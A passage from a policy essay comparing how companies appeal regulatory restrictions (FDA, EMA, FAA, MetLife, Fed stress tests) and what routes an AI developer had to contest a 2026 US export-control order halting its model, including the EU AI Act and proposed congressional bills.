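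The FDA granted 23 of the 140 appeals that its drug centre reviewed between 2003 and 2014, or 16%, according to agency figures quoted in *Formal Dispute Resolution* (Torrente and Kaur, 2018). RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that the FDA granted five appeals and denied 55 from fiscal year 2011 to 2014, a rate of 8%. If the two counts are comparable, the FDA granted about 18 of 80 appeals in the earlier years, or 23%. The agency also turns some requests away without reviewing them, as it did when Amarin appealed over its fish-oil drug Vascepa, according to Pink Sheet's *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try Dispute Resolution*.

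Torrente and Kaur, lawyers who handle such appeals, argue that many of these denials were victories for the companies. In one of their cases, the reviewers wanted at least one more large trial of a drug for a life-threatening condition. The senior office denied the appeal but said an outside advisory committee should weigh the existing data. The committee voted in favour, and the FDA approved the drug without another trial. Because the appeal had passed through two levels, the agency counted it as two denials. In another case, the senior office rejected both the company's and the reviewers' methods of handling missing data and suggested a third. With that method the result was statistically significant, and the FDA approved the drug.

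The lawyers estimate that the FDA would count their cases from 2015 to 2018 as three appeals granted and nine denied. They themselves count nine products, seven of which (78%) got an easier path to approval than the reviewers had offered. The lawyers chose which cases to take, decided what counted as a win, and earn fees from companies that appeal, so that figure is weak evidence about appeals in general. Still, the FDA did approve products without the new trials its reviewers had demanded. Pink Sheet's *Tired Of Winning* describes Agile Therapeutics as another company that lost its appeal and still benefited. An outsider who wants to know whether a demand was excessive should therefore check whether officials later dropped it, not just whether the appeal was denied.

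When a company appeals a refusal by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the same drug committee re-examines the decision under a new lead assessor. The committee considers only the points the company raises and the data the committee already had. It has 60 days to decide after receiving the company's detailed arguments. Companies can also argue in person, and the minutes of the committee's June meeting list one such session (EMA, 2025).

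Pink Sheet's *Zero Success For Companies Appealing Negative CHMP Opinions In EU Last Year* reports that all five re-examinations the agency completed in one year, apparently 2017, failed. Five cases are too few to establish much, since all five would fail in about one year in six even if each had a 30% chance of success. The committee does sometimes change its mind. According to EMA, it first refused Daybu, a drug for the developmental disorder Rett syndrome, then recommended it on re-examination for a narrower group of patients. *CHMP Backs 13 New Medicines, Maintains Negative Opinion of Sarepta’s Exondys* (Mezher, 2018) reports that in September 2018 the committee upheld its refusal of Exondys, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne. The FDA had approved Exondys two years earlier, so a company can lose before one expert body on a question that another has decided in its favour.

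### Aviation

The FAA can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately through an emergency order. In 2000, Congress created a quick way to challenge these orders, after the case of Bob Hoover, a famous air-show pilot. The FAA had grounded him in 1993 for medical reasons, although the doctors who had examined him found him fit.

A pilot now has two days from receiving an order to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review the claim that there is an emergency. The statute sets this limit and the NTSB cannot extend it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*. One of the NTSB's judges must rule within five days. If the judge finds no emergency, the pilot can fly until the appeal against the order itself ends. Otherwise the order stays in force. The pilot has ten days to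 file that appeal, and the NTSB must decide it within 60 days.

AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* follows the first 24 petitions, up to October 2000, none of which succeeded. Judge William Fowler heard them all. He threw out six for procedural mistakes, such as missing the deadline or leaving out a copy of the order, and denied the other 18. Chance alone could produce 18 straight denials even if pilots' true success rate were about 15%, but a better explanation is that Fowler had to assume that every fact the FAA alleged was true. When the article's author asked him what circumstances could justify suspending an order, he replied that it "would be hard to think of any".

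In one of those cases, the FAA audited the school that had trained Baird, an aircraft dispatcher at Continental Airlines, and found gaps in its records. She promptly sent in certified details of her training and heard nothing for about five months, until the agency suspended her certificate in an emergency order. Fowler called this "quite dismaying", but he upheld the FAA's finding of an emergency because he had to accept its claim that nobody could show she was qualified. An outsider who saw only the result could not have told from it whether she was qualified.

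The FAA's lawyers defend the presumption by arguing that nobody can hear evidence on the facts in five days, and that a full hearing follows within 60. Pilots' groups answer that a grounded pilot may lose a livelihood in 60 days. The Transport Workers Union proposed that the FAA should have to show that it will probably win, as anyone asking a court for a temporary order must. NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) weighs these arguments and proposes keeping the presumption. NBAA (2012), the business aviation association, reports that the final rule kept it.

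The NTSB proposed to write into the rules that judges may consider evidence on whether the matter is urgent. Its proposal describes a recent petition that succeeded on such evidence. The FAA had revoked a pilot's certificates because he had allegedly left a drug test before finishing it. He showed that he had passed a breath test and a second drug test, taken at his own expense, within about three hours. The judge still had to assume that he had walked out, but could conclude that he was no immediate danger. The evidence on how often such petitions succeed is vague. One supporter of the current rule told the NTSB that it had upheld the FAA's emergency findings in "the vast majority of cases".

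Pilots and airlines do better when the NTSB hears the facts. In August 2007 the FAA issued an emergency order against Michael Tarascio, the owner of a charter firm, whom it accused of making false entries in maintenance logs. An NTSB judge overturned the order in less than five weeks, which AIN's *NTSB overturns FAA certificate revocation* (2007) called unusual. Two years later the NTSB found that the FAA had not supported its case against the airline Air Trek, and later awarded the company its legal fees. The NTSB did not seem to favour either side in its 2002 appeals, according to AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*. The NTSB now has less freedom over penalties. A federal appeals court ruled in *Pham v. NTSB* that it must accept the FAA's choice of penalty unless the law or the facts fail to support it, according to AOPA, a pilots' association.

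### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators, place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. In December 2014, the council voted nine to one to place the insurer MetLife under this supervision. By then, the council's staff had met MetLife's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from the company.

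MetLife sued in January 2015. By law the judge could overturn the decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", so she had to uphold it if it had a rational basis, even if she would have decided differently. MetLife won in March 2016. Collyer (2016) gave two reasons in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

Judge Collyer ruled against the council mainly because it had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. In 2012 the council had written that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, using measures such as its debt. With MetLife it assumed distress and looked only at the consequences. The guidance also said that a threat had to be severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The council added up what MetLife's creditors and trading partners had at stake, without subtracting the collateral they held,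 and concluded that they "could" lose money. It did not estimate the damage to the economy. Collyer accepted that regulators may change their minds, but ruled that they must acknowledge the change and give reasons.

She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what its decision would cost MetLife. The company had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more vulnerable, and the council never answered that argument.

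A company may lose the right to make an argument in court if it didn't first raise it with the regulator. Collyer rejected MetLife's argument that its large foreign business made it ineligible for the council's list. She held that the company had forfeited parts of that argument by not raising them with the council, and that they would have failed anyway.

MetLife's win shows that the council had not justified its decision by its own rules. It does not establish that MetLife could fail harmlessly, which was not the question before Collyer. Her finding about losses comes closest to that question, because a council with good evidence of severe damage would have had every reason to estimate it. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported the council on appeal, argued that she had replaced the council's judgement with her own. It added that the council could not have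 weighed the costs, because the Federal Reserve had not yet decided what rules MetLife would face.

No higher court settled the dispute. Appeal judges heard arguments in October 2016 but put the case on hold after the administration changed, according to Regulation Tomorrow. In January 2018, the two sides asked the court to dismiss the appeal. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who by then chaired the council, said he was pleased, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Pulls Back from MetLife’s ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Designation* (2018). Because new officials who disliked the old policy gave up the appeal, the way it ended is weak evidence about whether the designation was right.

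### Banks' capital requirements

Every year the Federal Reserve models how much capital each large American bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses the result to set the bank's stress capital buffer, which is extra capital equal to at least 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A larger buffer leaves the bank with less to pay out to shareholders. Since 2020, a bank that thinks its buffer is too high has had 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider, and the Fed normally has 30 days to answer.

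When a bank asks the Fed to reconsider its new capital buffer, Fed staff who had no part in building the models examine the request, and the Fed's board decides. The staff look for errors in the data and check that the models worked as intended under the Fed's published policies. A bank cannot win by showing that a model is badly designed if the model works as intended. The Fed does not have to grant a hearing. The new buffer normally takes effect on 1 October, so the old one applies while the request is pending.

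In August 2020 the Fed refused all five banks that had asked it to reconsider their capital requirements (BMO, Capital One, Citizens, Goldman Sachs and Regions). The Fed said that a separate group had checked the results for errors (Federal Reserve, 2020). Twenty-five days later, it announced that it had overestimated banks' losses on certain public welfare investments (Federal Reserve, 2020). The correction cut Goldman's total capital requirement from 13.7% to 13.6% and that of Morgan Stanley, which had not appealed, from 13.4% to 13.2%. This shows that the Fed could refuse an appeal when its number was wrong, though it does not show that Goldman's request was sound.

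On 26 June 2024 the Fed told Goldman Sachs that its capital buffer would rise from 5.5% to 6.4%. Two days later Goldman Sachs (2024) published a complaint from its chief executive, David Solomon, that the increase ignored "the strategic evolution of our business". In the Federal Reserve's *Response to request for reconsideration of The Goldman Sachs Group* (2024), officials accepted that the models had treated two sets of one-off costs as recurring, including write-downs on GreenSky, a lending business that Goldman had sold. They rejected the bank's broader arguments that the models put too much weight on recent performance and that total assets are a poor guide to future expenses. The Fed lowered the buffer to 6.2%. All eight earlier requests had failed, according to Banking Dive.

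Solomon's public complaint was general, and outsiders could not check it. The arguments that worked concerned particular entries in Goldman's accounts, which the Fed's staff could look up. The rejected arguments still had some effect. The Fed promised to show banks more of its projections and told its staff to look for weaknesses in the models that Goldman had criticised.

Morgan Stanley won a larger cut in its preliminary stress capital buffer in 2025, from 5.1% to 4.3%, with two of its fourteen arguments. In its *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley’s preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025), the Federal Reserve found that two models had not worked correctly for the bank and rejected the other arguments. The decision took about eleven weeks because the bank had asked for more time.

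Banks now have another way to challenge the design of the stress test models. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It left existing buffers unchanged while it considered the changes (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

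### The procedures side by side

| Procedure | Who decides | How fast | Evidence | What overturns the decision | Restriction meanwhile | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA formal dispute resolution | The decision-maker's supervisor | Usually 30 days per level | Existing file | The supervisor disagrees with it | Stays in force | 23 of 140 granted, 2003–2014 |
| EMA re-examination | Same committee, new lead assessor | 60 days from the company's arguments | Data the committee already had | The committee changes its mind | Drug stays off the market | 0 of 5 in one year |
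| FAA emergency finding | NTSB judge | 5 days | FAA's allegations, taken as true, and evidence on urgency | No emergency even if the allegations are true | Stays in force | 0 of 24 in 2000 |
| FAA emergency order | NTSB judge, then the board | 60 days | Full hearing | The FAA fails to prove its case | Stays in force unless a judge finds no emergency | No clear tilt in NTSB appeals of all kinds, 2002 |
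| Oversight council designation | Federal judge | No deadline; about 15 months for MetLife | The council's record | An arbitrary and capricious decision | Stays in force | MetLife won |
| Fed reconsideration | The Fed's board | 30 days, often longer | The bank's request and data | Wrong data or a model that did not work as intended | Old buffer applies | 2 of 10 partly granted, 2020–2025 |

### Why most appeals fail

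A success rate like the FDA's 16% could arise because companies' objections are weak, because reviewers defer to the agency, or because officials give way early when a company has a strong case, which leaves the weak cases to go to appeal. Outsiders should draw very different conclusions from each explanation.

Very different conditions can produce the same appeal success rate of about 16%. This happens if only 10% of the companies that appeal are right and fairly accurate reviewers overturn 90% of mistaken restrictions and 8% of justified ones. It also happens if half of the companies are right but deferential reviewers overturn only 30% of mistaken restrictions and 2% of justified ones. In a third case, 200 companies object, half of them are right, and officials quietly give way to 89 of those 100. The other 11 appeal, along with the 100 that are wrong, and reviewers as accurate as those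 in the first case rule for about 16%.

| Explanation | Share of objecting companies that are right | Chance that a company is right if it wins its appeal | Chance that it is right if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak objections | 10% | 56% | 1% |
| Deferential reviewers | 50% | 94% | 42% |
| Early settlement | 50% | 55% | 1% |

A low success rate for appeals makes a new objection less believable if appeals fail because the objections are weak. But if officials settle strong cases early, few appeals may succeed even when half of all new objections are sound.

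Deference to the FAA explains why pilots lost their early challenges to emergency findings. The judge had to accept the FAA's account, and he denied all 18 of the first petitions that had no procedural mistakes. In the 2002 appeals, when the NTSB heard the facts, pilots did about as well as the agency, although many of those were ordinary cases. Deference also matters at the Fed, where a bank can lose an appeal even if it is right that a model is crude.

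Some objections are surely weak as well. A large drug trial costs millions of dollars, so a company told to run another one may appeal even with a small chance of winning. Morgan Stanley's twelve failed arguments cost it little more than lawyers' fees. If weak objections were the main reason FDA appeals fail, appeals that lawyers had screened should do much better. Torrente and Kaur turn away clients whose prospects look poor, and their success rate was 25% by the FDA's method of counting. But they had only 12 appeals, and a group of that size with the average 16% chance of success would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

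In Europe, companies withdraw many weak applications before there is a decision to appeal. EMA figures for 2025 show 104 favourable opinions, seven refusals and 22 withdrawals. A company that expects a refusal can usually avoid a public one by withdrawing, so those that continue and then ask for re-examination are presumably more confident in their case. If so, the five failed re-examinations in one year are partly due to the committee reviewing its own work.

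Early settlement is the hardest explanation to measure, because cases that officials drop aren't counted. The FAA can withdraw a complaint shortly before the hearing. It did so against two people, Turner and Coonan, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that they could not recover their legal fees because they had not legally "prevailed". The Fed's correction of September 2020 lowered Goldman's requirement too, yet the bank's request still counts as a failure. Success rates therefore understate how often objectors have a point, though nobody can tell from these records by how much.

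## The appeal routes open to an AI developer

No American law sets out how officials can recall an AI model or how a developer can contest a recall. A bank that disputes its capital buffer knows which office will hear its appeal and roughly when to expect an answer, but Anthropic had no such procedure on 12 June. Lutnick used export law, so Anthropic had only the rights of an exporter. An exporter can appeal inside the Commerce Department, but it has much less access to the courts than a bank does.

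### The provisions behind the June order

The Commerce Department sends "is informed" letters fairly regularly, mostly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that these letters require licences for sales to particular customers who may be developing weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions often follow. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took the same form but covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth the article calls unprecedented.

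According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence users from a fixed list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets Commerce require a licence when officials see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such users. But the order also shut out Canadians and Germans. The best defence of the wider ban is that Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a blanket ban would also depend on Fable's safeguards being too weak, which the two sides disputed.

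The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. However, it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. A challenger could have quoted Kessler, who told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order. Commerce could have answered that in 2018 it asked for comments on a list of emerging technologies that included AI. But that list named broad categories and predated these models by years.

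### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff.

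Outputs are a harder case. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a reply that helps someone build attack software might qualify. But Harvard Law Review points out that the letter named the models without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they might help with.

Access is the weakest basis of the three. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that members doubted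 whether existing law covered such use.

Commerce's best answer is that a rival could use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the responses. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. That comparison helps Anthropic less if distillation is as practical as the company's own warnings suggest. Even then, distillation would justify limits on bulk querying better than a ban on every foreign user.

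Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software. This argument seems weak to me, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy.

None of these arguments concerns whether the model was dangerous. If a judge had ruled that a model's reply is not an export, Fable 5 would have become available again without anyone testing the jailbreak, and outsiders would have learned nothing about whether Anthropic's technical claims were true.

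### Appealing inside the Commerce Department

The export regulations allow anyone directly harmed by one of the bureau's decisions to appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. Kessler, who held that post, reported to Lutnick and later defended the order in Congress. The procedure may not cover a letter signed by the Secretary. If it does, Anthropic would have been asking Kessler to overrule his boss.

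The order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless Kessler agreed to suspend it. He could have held an informal hearing but did not have to, and the regulations require an answer only within a reasonable time.

Even so, one reason to appeal was that the under secretary must explain his decision in writing, and Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. A company that expects to lose might still appeal to get a document it can publish and outside experts can check.

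Anthropic could also have applied for the licence that the letter required. The bureau normally has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. If it intends to refuse, it must explain why and give the applicant 20 days to respond. The June order lasted 18 days, so either procedure could have outlasted it.

### The limits on court review

MetLife won its case because a judge could review whether the regulators' decision was arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act rules out that kind of challenge for most export decisions. It exempts them from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require agencies to consult the public on new rules and that let people challenge agency decisions in court.

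A company can argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but it has to show that they broke a specific and clear prohibition. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The list names foreign parties that exporters cannot supply without a licence. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow a listing on human rights grounds, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in 2022.

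Anthropic's argument about remote access would probably have failed this test, because the statute does not clearly exclude remote access from exports. An objection to the missing interagency process would have a better chance, because the statute requires that process.

In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers what this means for the Entity List and expects courts to keep upholding the Bureau of Industry and Security's broad national security decisions.

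Unlike a company that obeys an export order, a company that breaks one has a right to a formal hearing before officials can fine it. But it also risks criminal prosecution, and individuals can face up to 20 years in prison.

### Constitutional claims

Courts assume that Congress lets them hear constitutional claims unless a statute clearly rules them out. The most useful precedent for a developer is the case of Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals. Ralls bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them under a law that barred courts from reviewing his decision. Two years later the D.C. Circuit ruled that the company still had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

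Anthropic could have made a Ralls claim, which gets a company the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. It already had Amazon's report, so the new evidence would have been whatever else was unclassified, perhaps including CAISI's test results. After the company replies, the officials who made the decision can make the same one again.

Anthropic could also have claimed that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its public criticism. Some evidence supported this. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and Sacks denied any connection. Proof of hostility would not have shown that the model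 was safe, because officials who disliked the company might also have had a sound reason to act.

### Why no court ruled on the order

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that Fable and its replies were informational materials, which the government may not block under sanctions law. Harvard Law Review points out that the export regulations lack that limit, so this argument relied on a statute that Lutnick had not used.

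Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped its case. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Courts generally will not rule on an order that has ended. They make exceptions when officials could easily repeat it, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but Legion would have had to spend money fighting controls that had already been lifted.

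Anthropic did not sue over the order. That is slight evidence against its case, because a company that is right has more to gain from a judge's ruling. If 15% of companies under a mistaken restriction would sue in these circumstances, and 5% of those under a justified one, not suing would lower the chance that Anthropic is right from 34% to about 32%. The effect is small because suing was unattractive either way, since the law was unfavourable and both sides wanted a quick settlement.

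### The Pentagon's supply chain label

Anthropic was willing to sue the government, and did so when the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. The law also gave it a better chance in that case, because Congress has expressly allowed courts to review some supply chain exclusions, including whether the evidence supports them. A developer that the Pentagon refuses to buy from can therefore have more rights in court than one whose model Commerce has shut off worldwide.

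The Pentagon had issued its designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other while it considered the case.

At a later hearing, the California judge appeared unconvinced that the label rested on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. In Washington, a divided panel ruled that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider, though such requests rarely succeed. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for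 refusing the Pentagon's demands.

These cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat a model recall. The label kept Claude out of defence work but left it on sale to everyone else, and the dispute began over contract terms. The judges had to decide whether the military could reject a supplier and why it had done so, not whether a jailbreak made a public product too dangerous to sell.

### The European Union

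The EU's AI Act has a procedure specifically for AI models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers were to begin in August 2026.

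A dispute would normally go through several steps:

1. The Commission evaluates the model, sometimes with independent experts, and can demand access to it.
2. It can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
3. Before acting, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. In urgent cases it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.
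4. It must state the exact grounds for its decision.
5. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law.

EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. They would probably treat a request under the Act as binding, despite the name, because a provider can be fined for ignoring it.

If the Commission had made the June decision, it would have had to give Anthropic written grounds, which Lutnick did not do. Unless the Commission had found the matter urgent, the ten working days would have run until 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5.

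A court challenge does not by itself suspend the measure. To get a suspension, the company has to show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court rules. EU judges usually treat lost revenue as reparable. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that Pfizer sold as an additive for animal feed, because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines. In 1999 the court refused Pfizer's request to suspend the ban, and in 2002 Pfizer lost the full case.

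One part of the Pfizer ruling could still help a developer. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk from the additive, and the court allowed the institutions to disregard that advice only if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. If such a rule had applied in Washington, and CAISI did think Fable's original safeguards extraordinarily strong, Lutnick would have had to explain why he disagreed.

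### Voluntary review under the June executive order

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, invites developers to submit their most capable models for government testing before release. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, explain that the review lasts up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, and that a classified benchmark determines which models it covers. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. They describe no appeal, which is unsurprising since a company can formally decline the review.

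A developer may still feel unable to decline. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that on 1 August officials finished their secret framework for judging new models but did not disclose its legal basis. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that the White House two months later unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. It has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

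A developer that delays a model at officials' request has little it can challenge in court. Judges usually require a final decision by an agency, and a phone call asking for a delay is not one. The developer can try to show that the request was a threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. That ruling helps only if the request targets speech, but a company making this argument would use evidence like Kessler's remark about the "tools at our disposal."

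### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic circulated a fourth proposal in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The appeal provisions are clearest in Anthropic's draft and in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

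| Proposal | Who may block a model | What they must show | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, in a written finding | Expedited hearing, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | A detailed case that the model poses a risk | In court, before any block |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce, by withholding approval | The developer needs approval before release | A lawsuit, unless the bill limits it |
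| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | A lawsuit, unless the bill limits it |

The last two entries rest on the general rule that a company can sue a federal agency over a final decision, because Hashim and colleagues do not discuss appeals.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes two kinds of emergency order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

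The definition of catastrophic risk would have helped Anthropic in June. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberweapons, the model must provide help that is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would therefore have been central to the case, and Lutnick would have had to show that Fable offered attackers something those models did not.

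The Secretary could also have issued a narrower order. The bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), allows an order to apply to particular people, uses or means of access, or to depend on specified facts about how the model is deployed. Lutnick might have suspended Fable's coding features until Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique.

The July version would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence, so a later Secretary might argue that export controls were still available on that separate ground. The 45-day limit would not have helped Anthropic either, because the June order ended after 18 days. A hearing would have had to start within about a week to make a difference.

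#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

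Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The bill would also let evaluators certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state law and suggested later proposals would address some of the other problems.

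A good argument for review without deference is that a verdict against a company is more informative when the judge has examined the evidence afresh than when the judge almost always sides with the agency. But Anthropic would want a high barrier to recalls whether or not its models were safe, so its proposal for such review is weak evidence that its objection in June was sound. The proposal would be more persuasive if the company also accepted a short automatic suspension while the court decided, because that would cost it revenue whenever officials had a plausible case.

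#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require advanced models to be approved before release, and independent organisations would test them. A developer that contested a refusal would have to keep its model off the market during the dispute, as a drug maker does.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before release. These evaluators would already know how a model's safeguards worked when a dispute began, but they would not be neutral in an appeal against their own department. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Unless Congress changed this, the Secretary could halt a model well before there were standards that the developer could cite in its defence.

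Other proposals would let more officials act. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Without an exclusive-means rule like the FRONTIER Act's, a developer that won against one department could face a new order from another.

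### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Officials have a strong argument for acting before anyone reviews their decision. A model can reach millions of users in a day, and nobody can retrieve an attack tool once someone has copied it. If there is a 30% chance that a restriction is mistaken, imposing it at once does less harm on average than waiting for a judge, provided that a day with a dangerous model on sale is more than 0.43 times as harmful as a day with a harmless one withdrawn (0.3 ÷ 0.7). Even if the chance of a mistake is 90%, acting first is better when the dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm per day, which a serious cyberattack could easily do.

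This argument supports quick action, but not exempting officials from review afterwards. A mistaken order does more harm each day it stands, and a review that begins after the shutdown does not delay it. The FAA can ground a pilot at once and still face a judge within five days. American constitutional law likewise lets officials act before a hearing in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows.

Defenders of unreviewed action can argue that judges are badly placed to assess a jailbreak or secret intelligence. This argument has some force. The early FAA petitions show that quick review achieves little when the judge has to accept the agency's facts, and a judge in an AI case would need technical experts who could test the model within days. Defenders can also argue that officials who expect a lawsuit may hesitate when they should act. That is harder to assess because hesitation leaves no record,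 but fear of blame also gives officials a reason to act too readily.

Unreviewed action also harms others besides the company. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the alarm among American allies, some of whom had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had directed that no company should be able to disable, without government approval, AI that American national security staff depend on. The order then forced Anthropic to cut off allied governments in much the same way.

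Officials could answer much of this criticism without acting more slowly. They could shut a model off immediately, give the company written reasons within two or three days, and let the order lapse unless an independent reviewer confirmed it within two weeks. On that timetable, a reviewer would have ruled on the June order by 26 June, four days before Lutnick withdrew it. If the evidence was good, officials would lose little by showing it to a reviewer with a security clearance.

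## Commitments made before the dispute

A reviewer who had to confirm or lift the June order within two weeks would have needed a standard to judge it by. Commerce had published none, and Anthropic first outlined its scale for rating jailbreaks on the day the order ended. A developer can avoid this problem by stating, before any dispute, what would count as a dangerous failure of its safeguards and what it would then do. The developer cannot tailor a standard to a dispute that has not yet begun, and anyone can later check its objection against that standard.

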